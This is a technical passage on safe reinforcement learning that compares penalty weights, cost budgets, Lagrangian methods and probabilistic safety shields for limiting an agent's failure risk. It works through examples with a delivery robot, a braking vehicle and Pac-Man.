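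Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth, and advise designers to penalise the first state from which failure is inevitable. For the vehicle, that means penalising it when it exceeds its braking limit, before it hits the wall. But a designer who knows that limit already knows the maximal safe set and could use it to build a filter.

The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the task reward. In a simulation by Massiani and colleagues, a satellite had to hold a given distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it earned reward only for resting at the right distance, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 whenever it was near the right distance, regardless of its speed, it could collect reward while flying past on its way to failure, and preventing this required a penalty of 111.

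When failures happen by chance, there may be no finite threshold above which a penalty eliminates the risk. The robot's shortcut adds a fixed 2% of risk, so a large enough penalty deters the robot from taking it. Suppose instead that the robot can cut a corner by any amount, and that accepting a failure probability $q$ raises its reward from 10 to $10 + 50\sqrt{q}$. Under a penalty $p$, the best choice is $q = (25/p)^2$. A penalty of 250 leaves a failure rate of 1%, and a penalty of 2,500 leaves 0.01%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. A perfect filter would forbid cutting the corner.

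Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with disturbances as long as some set of states remains safe under all of them. They leave open whether it holds for neural networks, which only approximate the values the proof relies on.

### Weights that are too small or too large

If the penalty is too small, the agent can earn more by failing than by staying safe, and a better learning algorithm only makes it better at finding the unsafe policy. In the theory of Massiani and colleagues, a very large penalty does no harm, because every penalty above the threshold has the same optimal policies. In practice, it slows learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 5 in a small grid world where a robot had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A random move replaced a quarter of the robot's actions. With small penalties the robot often ended up in the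 lava, and with large ones it took longer to settle on a policy.

Large penalty weights can also make a trained agent conservative. An agent that explores by adding random noise to its actions will often fail near the safety limit, even when its intended action is safe. A larger penalty makes that whole region look worse, and the agent may stop going there before it has learned to act precisely. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large weights make the estimated direction of improvement noisier.

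Designers search for a penalty weight by trial and error, and each trial can take a full training run. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see their surroundings through a camera, tested weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and found a wide range of compromises between reward and cost. It concluded that manual tuning can find many such compromises but cannot make the agent meet a given cost limit.

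### Cost budgets

A constrained Markov decision process states the limit directly:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected discounted sum of costs, and $d$ is the cost budget. Unlike a penalty, the budget is in units of the harm itself. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this also makes it harder to relax a requirement unnoticed, because a budget change from 1% to 2% is obvious, while a lower penalty can look like routine tuning. They still consider penalties suitable for mere preferences and concede that a limit met in training may not hold on new data.

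If the delivery robot may fail on 1% of its trips, it can take the shortcut, which fails 2% of the time, on half of them. Its average reward per trip is then $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 15 = 12.5$. A filter that tolerates no failure restricts the robot to the safe route and a reward of 10. The 2.5 difference comes from requiring zero failures instead of allowing 1%, not from a conservative filter. The filter blocks only the shortcut, which can fail, and any policy that never fails earns at most 10 even without a filter.

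The robot in this example uses its entire budget, as generally happens when risk earns reward. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in finite models, if every policy that would be best without a limit exceeds the budget, then every best policy within the budget uses all of it.

The proof uses the fact that, in these models, expected reward and expected cost depend only on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. For any two policies, there is a third whose visit frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, and its reward and cost are the same weighted averages. If a policy leaves some of the budget unused, mixing in a small enough share of the unconstrained optimum raises the reward and keeps the cost within the budget, so the original policy was not the best.

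For example, a robot that takes the shortcut on 30% of trips fails on 0.6% of them and gets a reward of 11.5. Each further 0.1 percentage points of risk would add 0.25, up to a reward of 12.5 at the risk limit. If the safe route gave a reward of 16, the theorem's condition would not hold, and the robot would use none of its risk budget.

A designer should therefore treat a cost budget as the amount of failure to expect. With a budget of 1%, the better the agent learns, the closer its failure rate will be to 1%. Real algorithms do not always use the full budget, and they then lose reward by being too cautious. In a navigation task that Fan and colleagues simulated, the two existing algorithms they tested stayed well below the budget. The new algorithm, which pushes the agent towards the limit from either side, stayed close to it and earned more reward.

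### A weight that adjusts itself

A fixed penalty cannot make the robot take the shortcut half the time. If it takes the shortcut on a share $\theta$ of its trips, its penalised reward is

$$10 + \theta\,(5 - 0.02p)$$

The best share is 1 when $p < 250$ and 0 when $p > 250$. At $p = 250$ every share scores 10, so the learner has no reason to prefer a share of one half. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that a penalty alone works poorly when the requirement allows some risk.

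Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. The weight, $\lambda$, is called a Lagrange multiplier, and the training problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. For a fixed $\lambda$, the agent improves its policy on the reward $r - \lambda c$, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) points out. The algorithm then updates the weight:

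$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and otherwise falls, though never below zero.

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 100, and the robot finds the best policy between updates. At first it always takes the shortcut, which puts it over budget by 0.01, so $\lambda$ rises by 1 per round. After about 250 rounds the safe route becomes the better choice and the robot switches to it. It is then under budget by 0.01, so $\lambda$ falls. From then on the robot switches between the two routes, takes the shortcut in about half of the rounds, and averages a failure rate of 1% and a reward of 12.5.

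*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the training problem above has the same optimal value as the original constrained problem if some policy stays strictly below the budget. A requirement of zero failures does not meet this condition, because no policy can have fewer than zero failures. The theorem is also limited to costs that add up over a run. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the two optimal values can differ when the limit applies to the worst moment of a run, such as the closest a robot comes to a person.

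Equal optimal values do not guarantee a good final policy. At any point in training, the robot in the example either always takes the shortcut or never does, so it is left with one of these policies when training stops. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general problem. They prove that an agent that keeps updating its weights as it acts will meet its constraints in the long run, and that its average reward falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks with the step size. They therefore give the policy the current weight as an additional input and continue the updates after training.

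The adjustment also takes time. In the example, the robot exceeds its budget for the first 250 rounds. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes violations during training to penalty weights that oscillate and overshoot. Its method adjusts the weight using the current excess and its trend as well as the accumulated excess. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual weight stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the limit, and can then lag behind the changing policy.

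Another solution is to penalise only the part of the cost that exceeds the budget:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\{0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\}$$

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for convex problems, the penalized problem has exactly the same solutions as the constrained one once $\kappa$ exceeds the optimal Lagrange multiplier. For the robot, any $\kappa$ above 250 makes taking the shortcut half the time the only optimal choice, because the first 1% of risk is not penalized and the penalty for any further risk exceeds the reward gained.

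The penalty needs a sharp corner at the budget. If it used the square of the excess instead, the robot would exceed its limit by $125/\kappa$, so even $\kappa = 125{,}000$ would leave a failure rate of 1.1%. The method also needs an estimate of the policy's overall failure rate, since one failure isn't enough to tell whether the agent is over budget.

Some algorithms don't use a penalty weight. Constrained policy optimization, the baseline in Oh and colleagues' experiments, solves a small constrained problem at every update. Others improve the reward while the agent is within its cost budget and reduce the cost when it goes over.

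### Two boundaries

"The boundary" in the claim that a trained policy can work nearer the boundary can mean either the edge of the failure set, which for the vehicle is the wall, or the edge of the maximal safe set, where the vehicle is moving at the highest speed from which it can still stop before hitting the wall.

A vehicle's distance from a wall does not by itself determine whether it can stop in time. With a braking strength of 1, a vehicle at a distance of 0.02 and a speed of 0.1 is almost touching the wall, but it is well under 0.2, the highest speed from which it could still stop. At a distance of 2 and a speed of 2.1, the vehicle needs a distance of 2.2 to stop, so it will crash whatever it does.

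A perfect filter lets the vehicle drive at its braking limit and creep right up to the wall, so a trained policy cannot gain anything over it just by going closer. The filter excludes only states outside the maximal safe set, where failure can no longer be ruled out. In a deterministic model such as the vehicle's, failure from those states is certain. If chance plays a part, as on the robot's shortcut, the system may still avoid failure.

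A perfect filter does not alter any policy that never fails, so a trained policy can beat it only by accepting some risk of failure. The robot that earns 12.5 does so by accepting failure on 1% of its trips.

A conservative filter can reduce reward without improving safety. For example, the filter that underestimates the brakes limits the vehicle to a speed of 0.71 at the marker. A trained policy that passes the marker at 1 earns more and is just as safe. This is the strongest argument for learning safety, because most filters in use are conservative to some degree.

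A trained policy that outperforms a filter may have found safe states that the filter wrongly excludes, or it may have entered unsafe states and been lucky so far. These cases are hard to tell apart because a record without failures is weak evidence of safety. A policy that fails on 1% of its trips still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row. If the tolerable failure rate is one in a million trips, the designer needs about three million trips without a failure to be 95% confident that the policy meets it.

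## The case for allowing a bounded risk

A designer who wants the reward that comes with some risk can keep the filter and let it accept a small chance of failure. The case for doing this is strongest where chance has a large effect on what happens next. If a gust can push a drone sideways at any moment, most moves near a building carry some chance of a crash, and a filter that tolerates no failure blocks all of them. In one test, described below, an agent had to cross a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, and a zero-failure filter allowed only 2% of the agent's proposed actions.

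As with the delivery robot's shortcut in the previous section, the safety requirement causes this loss of reward, and a looser limit on risk recovers part of it. It is harder to tell whether a filter can enforce a limit of 1% as well as a limit of zero.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

An early proposal came from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Let $m(s)$ be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and let $m(s,a)$ be the lowest that remains achievable after action $a$. Their filter, called a delta-shield, allows the action if

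$$\delta \cdot m(s,a) \le m(s)$$

where the designer picks $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions pass, and at $\delta = 0$ everything does. At $\delta = 0.5$ an action may carry up to twice the unavoidable risk. If the safest action in some state leads to failure 2% of the time, the filter allows an action with a 3% risk and blocks one with 5%. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do, even where every action is dangerous.

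The probabilities are in a lookup table, so $\delta$ can change while the agent is running. When the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower $\delta$ a little to allow more actions, then restore it once progress resumes.

The filter was tested on the arcade game Pac-Man with a simple learner trained on 300 games. In a small maze with one ghost, the filter raised the average score from −360 to 535 and the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the score rose from −129 to 340, but the agent won no games with or without the filter. The filter looked only ten steps ahead, which was too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Pac-Man loses 500 points when caught, so avoiding ghosts accounts for much of the gain. The experiment did not include a zero-failure filter for comparison, so it doesn't show how much reward the tolerance for risk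 added.

The delta-shield does not limit total risk, because it evaluates each action on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterward, which it may not do. Suppose a path has two optional hazards followed by an unavoidable one, and each causes failure 10% of the time. The lowest achievable risk is 0.1 at every point on the path. Taking one optional hazard raises the risk to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, which the shield allows at $\delta = 0.5$ because half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. It allows the other optional hazard for the same reason, and an agent that takes both fails with probability 0.271. If the path had twenty optional hazards, the shield would allow them all, and an agent that took every one would fail 89% of the time.

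The rule can also be too strict. If the lowest achievable risk is zero, the condition becomes $\delta \cdot m(s,a) \le 0$, and for any $\delta > 0$ only actions with no risk pass. The filter therefore allows risky actions only in states where some risk is unavoidable. The delivery robot can always take its safe route, so a delta-shield with $\delta > 0$ never lets it take the shortcut.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to failure with high probability. They consider a stricter rule that assumes the worst possible choices after each action, but point out that it may leave the agent with no allowed action.

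The ten-step horizon is a further limitation, because limiting the risk in each short window still lets risk build up over a longer run. An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing in every ten steps has a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 steps. Jansen and colleagues chose the short horizon partly because the probability of failure over an unlimited run is often one.

### Why no filter can be both safe and maximally permissive

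When the allowed probability of failure is zero, a single filter can prevent every failure without ever altering a safe policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any limit strictly between zero and one, no single filter can both enforce the limit and leave every policy that already meets it unaltered. Their proof uses a model with only five states.

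In a robot version of the example, each run starts in a left room or a right room with equal probability. Each room offers one safe action and one that is certain to cause failure. The robot is allowed to fail in at most half of all runs.

A policy that takes the risky action in only one room, either left or right, fails in half of the runs and so meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails.

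Suppose the robot is in the left room and proposes the risky action. If the filter blocks it, the filter alters a safe policy, the one that takes the risky action only in the left room. So a maximally permissive filter must allow it. By the same argument, the filter must allow the risky action in the right room. But then the policy that takes the risky action in both rooms also passes unaltered, and that policy always fails.

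A nonzero risk limit is difficult to enforce because the filter observes only one room per run, so it cannot distinguish policies that differ only in the room the robot did not enter. With a limit of zero this doesn't matter, because an action that can lead to failure is unacceptable whatever the robot would have done elsewhere. A program that could inspect the whole policy in advance could compute its total risk, but a filter in the sense of Heck and colleagues uses only the states and choices in the current run.

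The example works for other limits too. For a limit of 10%, suppose 5% of runs fail whatever the robot does, 5% lead to each room, and the rest end safely. One risky choice then brings the failure rate to exactly 10%, and two bring it to 15%.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated filters

A filter with a positive risk limit must assume something about what the agent would do in situations the agent did not reach. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic filter, which assumes the safest behaviour in those situations, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the most dangerous.

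The optimistic filter keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[m(s_k,a_k) - m(s_k)\big]$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability that a run reaches step $k$ in the way this one did. It lets the agent's choices through until the total would exceed the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. In the two-room example, a risky action adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which just fits, so the filter allows it in either room. The optimistic filter never alters a safe policy, but it also lets through the policy that always fails.

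The pessimistic filter starts from the most dangerous policy possible and tracks how much safer the agent has been. It allows a risky action only when this difference is large enough to bring the total risk within the limit. In the two-room example it allows no risky actions, because it assumes that the robot would fail in the other room. It always stays within the limit, but it alters many safe policies.

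On the path with hazards, the two filters can make opposite decisions about the same choice. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the agent takes the first optional hazard half of the time. This adds 0.045 to the risk, which is within the optimistic filter's allowance of 0.1, so that filter accepts the choice. The most dangerous policy fails with probability 0.271, so the pessimistic filter requires the agent to reduce that probability by 0.071. The agent has so far reduced it by only 0.0405, so the pessimistic filter overrides the agent.

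A saturated filter, as Heck and colleagues call it, falls between these. It always keeps the risk within the limit, and it could not leave any additional policy unchanged without exceeding that limit. In the two-room example, one saturated filter permits the risky action only on the left and another permits it only on the right. Others permit it on the left with probability up to $p$ and on the right with probability up to $1-p$, so that the total risk is at most $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$. There are infinitely many saturated filters in this example, and none permits every policy that another permits and more. Heck and colleagues prove that every model has at least one saturated filter for any achievable limit, but the general proof gives no method for finding one.

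One method starts with a filter that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices. For each choice, it computes the worst total risk that any agent could reach if the filter also allowed that choice, and adds it only if that risk stays within the limit. The order of the log matters because a useless risk early on can leave too little of the limit for a useful one later.

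The method also works online, without a log. The filter blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and checks after the run whether it can allow that choice in future. It has to wait because, if it updated during the run, it would allow the risky action in whichever room the robot was in, left or right. Each update would look safe on its own, but the robot would fail every time.

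### How many more actions these filters allow

Heck and colleagues tested the filters on four simulated models: the slippery corridor, two maps for a delivery drone, and a battery-powered device that has to serve requests. The largest had about 87,000 states. They tested three limits on each model, using a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and a random one. They built the offline filter from a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

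On the smaller drone map, the greedy agent without a filter failed in 24.0% of runs. With a limit of 20%, the filters gave these results:

| Filter | Failure probability | Share of proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (no failures) | 0 | 0.207 |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 0.207 |
| Offline, without memory of the run | 0.054 | 0.239 |
| Online | 0.160 | 0.538 |
| Offline | 0.200 | 0.656 |
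| Delta-shield, additive version | 0.240 | 1 |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 1 |

The offline filter allowed about three times as many actions as the classical one, and the agent used up the risk limit, much as a reward-seeking agent uses up a cost budget in training. The additive delta-shield and the optimistic filter blocked nothing and let the agent exceed the limit. The original delta-shield behaved exactly like the classical filter in every test, whatever the value of $\delta$, because all four models had a policy that never fails.

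The gain depended heavily on the limit and the agent. With a limit of 5%, the offline filter allowed 25.9% of the greedy drone agent's actions, only slightly more than the classical filter's 20.7%. For the random agent on the same map, it allowed no more than the classical filter at any of the three limits. It was also sometimes stricter than necessary. The timid drone agent failed in only 1.4% of runs without a filter, but with a limit of 5% the offline filter still blocked about 14% of its actions.

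These numbers don't measure reward. Heck and colleagues did not report how many parcels the drone delivered or how long it took, and the share of allowed actions can be a poor guide to reward, as the earlier ten-corridor example showed. They also kept each agent fixed, so the tests don't show how much reward an agent would get after training with one of these filters.

### Whether one good policy is enough

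The impossibility theorem applies to filters that must permit every safe policy. An agent with a single task needs only the best policy within the risk limit, and a filter can always permit that one. The filter lets the agent follow this policy exactly and, from the moment the agent deviates, allows only the safest actions. Each deviation then lowers the risk from that point on, so the limit holds. For any given task, some filter therefore keeps the risk within the limit without losing any reward.

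The best filter depends on the task. Suppose the risky action earns 10 in the left room and 4 in the right room, while the safe actions earn nothing. The robot can average 5 per run with a filter that permits the risk on the left, but only 2 with one that permits it on the right, although the two filters are equally safe and equally saturated. If the rewards were swapped, the filter that permits the risk on the right would earn more.

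With a limit of zero, the designer can build one filter and use it for every task, which is a main attraction of the approach that Oh and colleagues recommend. A positive limit requires a decision about where the risk is worth taking. In the offline method, the log determines this. If the log comes from a reward-seeking agent, the selected risks will tend to be ones that increase reward, but they are not guaranteed to be the best ones. The agent is better placed to make this decision because it learns the rewards.

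### Letting the agent divide its risk allowance

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent this choice. They add a number $q$ to the state, which is the probability of failure the agent may still incur from here on. It starts at the overall limit. With each action, the agent also announces how much allowance $q(s')$ it will have in each possible next state $s'$. The filter accepts the proposal if

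$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge m(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

The first condition keeps the average allowance from growing. The second ensures that the agent's allowance is never less than the risk it cannot avoid. If the agent randomises between actions, the first condition applies to the average over those actions.

An agent that starts with an allowance of 0.01 fails in at most 1% of runs. A failure state has an unavoidable risk of 1, so its allowance must be 1. If more than 1% of runs failed, those runs alone would push the average allowance over all runs above 0.01, but that average never rises above its starting value.

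Suppose the limit on the path with hazards is 0.2. If the agent takes the first optional hazard, the 10% of runs that fail there use up 0.1 of the allowance. The remaining 0.1 is shared among the 90% of runs that survive, so each has an allowance of 0.111. The second optional hazard needs 0.19, so the filter blocks it. An agent that skips the first hazard still has its full 0.2 and may take the second. The remaining allowance is therefore the only information about the past that the filter needs.

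The two-room example also stops being a problem. Before entering either room, a robot with an allowance of 0.5 announces how it will divide that allowance between them. It can take 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 for each. This commitment sets the robot's allowance in each room, so the filter can check actions in one room without assumptions about the other. Every safe policy in the example fits one of these divisions. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns filters that receive only the proposed action.

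Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the filter uses the exact values of $m$, the best policy in the enlarged model earns as much reward as the best policy of any kind that keeps the limit. If the filter uses slightly cautious estimates of $m$, the loss shrinks to zero as the estimates improve, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. For a finite model with a limit above zero, this is the counterpart of Oh and colleagues' theorem. The delivery robot with an allowance of 0.01 per trip could take the shortcut half the time and earn 12.5, the same as under a cost budget, and the filter would enforce the limit from the first training trip.

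However, the agent must learn how to divide its risk allowance as well as how to act, which makes the learning problem larger. An already trained agent doesn't output allowances, so a designer can't simply add this filter to it. The method also requires a model with known probabilities for everything that affects safety.

In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues with failure limits between 0.1% and 5%, the filtered agents reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1 in four grid worlds. They always learned more slowly than an unfiltered agent, and much more slowly in two worlds where the shortest route led through lava and the agent had to find a bridge or a way around. The researchers did not train an agent with a zero-failure filter, so the experiments don't show how much reward the agents gained from being allowed some risk.

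### Limiting how dangerous a single situation may become

A limit on total risk permits some behaviour that a designer may not want. If a robot has moved its whole risk allowance to the left room, the filter will let it take an action there that is certain to fail. The limit holds only on average over all runs, so the risk in a run that enters the left room can be much higher.

In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli extend the method to requirements that also limit the danger of individual situations. One example requires that, with a probability of at least 90%, a run never enters a state from which the chance of staying safe is below 60%. They suggest that a person might want to take over in such a state. The filter keeps one number for each probability in the requirement, and the agent specifies how each one will change.

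As before, every policy the agent tries during training satisfies the requirement, and the best policy in the enlarged model earns as much as any policy that satisfies it, though a learning algorithm may not find that best policy. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli trained agents on four tasks with the 90% requirement and with a looser 50% requirement. They plot rewards only for these two requirements, with no other method for comparison, so the plots don't show how close the agents came to the optimum.

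### When the probabilities are unknown

All of these filters depend on probabilities that a designer rarely knows. If the designer estimates them from data and treats the estimates as exact, an estimate that is slightly too low may lead the filter to allow too much risk. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a range for each probability. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator and compute ranges that together contain all the true values with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The agent again divides a risk allowance, but the filter applies the condition on the average allowance to the worst probabilities within the ranges. The limit then holds for the real system with the chosen confidence.

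With little data, the ranges are wide and the filter is strict. Suppose the model has 1,000 transitions to estimate and the designer wants 95% confidence in all of them at once. If 100 trials of an action never lead to a certain hazard, the method of *Robust Shielding* must still allow for a hazard probability of up to 10%. This bound falls to 1.1% after 1,000 trials without the hazard and 0.05% after 20,000. The designer can avoid this extra caution for hazards known to be impossible, but not for rare ones.

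This is conservatism in the strict sense, because the filter blocks actions that are acceptable in the real system. Unlike the conservatism of a fixed pessimistic model, it fades as data accumulates. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues bound the loss of reward. For the part that comes from imprecise calculation, leaving aside the lack of data, the bound is

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{e}{e + \nu - \beta_0}$$

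where $Z$ is the largest reward or penalty per step, $\nu$ the limit, $\beta_0$ the calculated lowest risk from the start, and $e$ the largest error in the calculated risk of any state. With $Z = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\nu = 0.05$, $\beta_0 = 0.01$ and $e = 0.001$, the loss is at most 4.9, where the highest possible return is 100. If the lowest achievable risk were 0.049, so that the limit left hardly any slack, the bound would be 100 and would guarantee nothing. The theorem excludes a limit equal to the lowest calculated risk, which includes a requirement of zero failures.

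The result needs one more condition if the filter works with a simplified state. In Pac-Man, for example, the filter may track the positions of Pac-Man and the ghost and ignore the coins. The result still holds if Pac-Man's past moves determine which coins remain. If coins appeared at random, the best policy might take a risk only when a coin is nearby. A filter that ignores the coins could not confirm that the policy takes the risk so rarely, and might block it.

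The experiments covered two versions each of three tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 trials per action in each state. With few trials, the filtered agents earned clearly less than agents whose filter used the true probabilities, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the estimated probability ranges were at first too wide to build a filter. With more trials, the filtered agents earned close to as much. Filters that treated estimates as exact often allowed high rewards earlier, but frequently broke the risk limit when data was scarce.

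The tests are weaker evidence for safety than for reward. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues measured how often the agents met the requirement over 15 episodes and averaged the results over three training runs. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of getting through 15 without a failure. Confidence that the filter keeps risk within its limit therefore has to come from the proof, which assumes the simulator behaves like the real system. The sampling also requires trying the dangerous actions many times, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

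## What a safe set that is too small gives up

The theorem of Oh and colleagues requires the maximal safe set, but most designers have to use a smaller controlled invariant set inside it. Their filters therefore block some safe actions. More training does not help, because the agent can never take those actions. How much reward the agent loses depends on which states the smaller set leaves out.

### The best return inside a smaller set

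Let $\Omega$ be a controlled invariant set inside the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$. A filter built on $\Omega$ allows an action only if every state that could follow it is in $\Omega$. The proof by Oh and colleagues needs an invariant set at every step, but it needs the largest one only at the end, to show that the policies that stay inside are all the safe policies there are. Without that last step, it shows that the best return under the smaller filter is the best return of any policy that never leaves $\Omega$. From a start state $s$ in $\Omega$, the loss is therefore

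$$L(s) = \max_{\pi \text{ stays in } \Omega^*} V^\pi(s) \;-\; \max_{\pi \text{ stays in } \Omega} V^\pi(s)$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from $s$. The loss is never negative, because a policy that stays in $\Omega$ also stays in $\Omega^*$. It is zero exactly when some safe optimum that starts in $s$ never leaves $\Omega$. A designer can drop any part of the maximal safe set that such a policy doesn't visit, and the agent loses nothing.

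If every safe optimum leaves $\Omega$, the loss depends on how soon it does so. An agent can copy a safe optimum until the step $T$ at which that policy would take an action that might leave the set, and then do the best it can inside. Up to that step it has lost nothing, so

$$L(s) \le \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]\;\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

with rewards per step between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 0.7 if the policy first needs a blocked action after 500 steps. If it needs one after 10 steps, the bound is 90 out of a possible 100.

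The loss can also jump when the set shrinks a little. A robot 80 cm wide can get through a door 100 cm wide if the filter keeps it 5 cm away from everything, but not if the filter keeps it 15 cm away. With the larger margin, a robot whose only reward is in the next room loses all of it.

*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, a 2023 paper, treats the size of the safe set as the main measure of a filter's conservatism and links larger sets to better performance. This link holds when one set contains the other, because the larger set permits every policy the smaller one does. Otherwise, the larger set can be worse. For this robot, a set that covers 95% of the safe states but not the doorway is worse than a small set that covers only its route.

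### Assuming half the braking strength

In the earlier example of the vehicle and the wall, a filter that assumes half the true braking strength lowers the speed limit at a distance of 0.5 from 1 to 0.71, a loss of 29%. The percentage is the same at every distance. A filter that assumes a share $c$ of the true strength keeps a share $\sqrt{c}$ of the speed limit, so assuming 90% lowers the limit by only about 5%.

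The lower limit makes a short trip take longer. Suppose the vehicle starts at rest at a distance of 1 from the wall, can accelerate at 1, and has to stop at the wall as soon as possible. With the correct limit, it accelerates for half the distance, reaches a speed of 1, brakes, and arrives after 2 time units. With the halved limit, it has to start braking after a third of the distance, at a speed of 0.82, and braking takes twice as long as accelerating. The trip takes 2.45 time units, 22% more.

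The same mistake hardly matters on a long trip. If the vehicle has a top speed of 1 and starts 100 away, it needs 101 time units with the correct limit and 101.5 with the halved one. The loss is zero if the vehicle only shuttles between two shelves, stays at least 0.5 from the wall, and has to keep its speed at or below 0.7 to avoid spilling its load, because the filter then never restricts it.

Designers accept such losses because a safe set that is too large is worse. A filter that assumes a braking strength of 2 would let the vehicle pass the 0.5 mark at a speed of 1.41, and the vehicle would then hit the wall at a speed of 1 even under full braking.

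### Where the missing states go

In small systems, numerical reachability analysis comes closest to the maximal safe set. For each state on a grid, it computes how near to failure the system must come. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recommends it when a system has few state variables and known equations of motion. Designers of larger systems have to simplify, and the simplifications usually leave some safe states out of the set.

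Many filters assume the worst disturbance at every moment. If wind can push the vehicle towards the wall with a strength of 0.5, the filter can count on only half the braking strength, so the vehicle loses 29% of its speed even on a calm day. *From Space to Time* (2025) warns that the safe set can become very conservative if the filter assumes the strongest disturbance everywhere, particularly when that disturbance occurs in only one place. For example, wind that blows only beside an open loading door would slow the vehicle along the whole building.

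*LEAP-CBF* (2026) assumes a limit on the total effort of the disturbance instead of its strength at each moment. Suppose gusts of strength 0.5 blow for at most 0.2 time units in total during one approach. They can then add at most 0.1 to the vehicle's speed, so the vehicle may pass the 0.5 mark at a speed of 0.9 instead of 0.71. But the guarantee no longer holds if the wind blows for longer than the designer allowed.

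A designer may also replace the full equations of motion with simpler ones, for example by treating a walking robot as a moving point. The filter then needs a margin for the difference between the two models. If the vehicle may be 0.1 nearer to the wall than the simple model predicts, its speed limit at 0.5 drops to 0.89 and it can never come within 0.1 of the wall. Zhang and colleagues compared a learned filter with one built on such a simplified model, and the section on filtered and penalty-trained agents discusses the result.

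Other losses come from the shape of the set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) covers filters that keep the state inside a convex set, such as a polytope, a shape with flat faces. These filters work well for linear systems with many state variables. But a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a pillar stands in the middle of a room, a convex safe set cannot contain both a position in front of the pillar and one directly behind it, because the line between them runs through the pillar. The filter therefore prevents a robot that starts in front of the pillar from reaching a goal directly behind it.

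Even where the maximal safe set is convex, as it is for the vehicle, a set with straight edges can exclude many safe states. A designer might limit the speed to $d$ up to a distance of 1, and to 1 beyond that. This set is invariant, because a vehicle that follows the sloping edge has to brake at a rate equal to its speed, which is never more than 1. At a distance of 0.5 the limit is 0.5, half the highest safe speed. More edges would recover most of the difference.

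### Judging safety by one way out

Like the rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues, many filters define the safe set indirectly by checking whether a fixed backup policy could still bring the system to a small terminal set, such as standing still, within a given time. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters. With a time limit of zero, only the terminal set counts as safe, and a longer limit enlarges the safe set.

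If the vehicle's backup policy brakes fully and the terminal set is standing still, a time limit of 0.5 restricts the speed to 0.5 at every distance, because a faster vehicle could not stop in time. Extending the limit beyond the longest possible stopping time gains nothing more, and the remaining speed restriction depends on the backup policy. If that policy brakes at only half strength, the vehicle is again restricted to 0.71.

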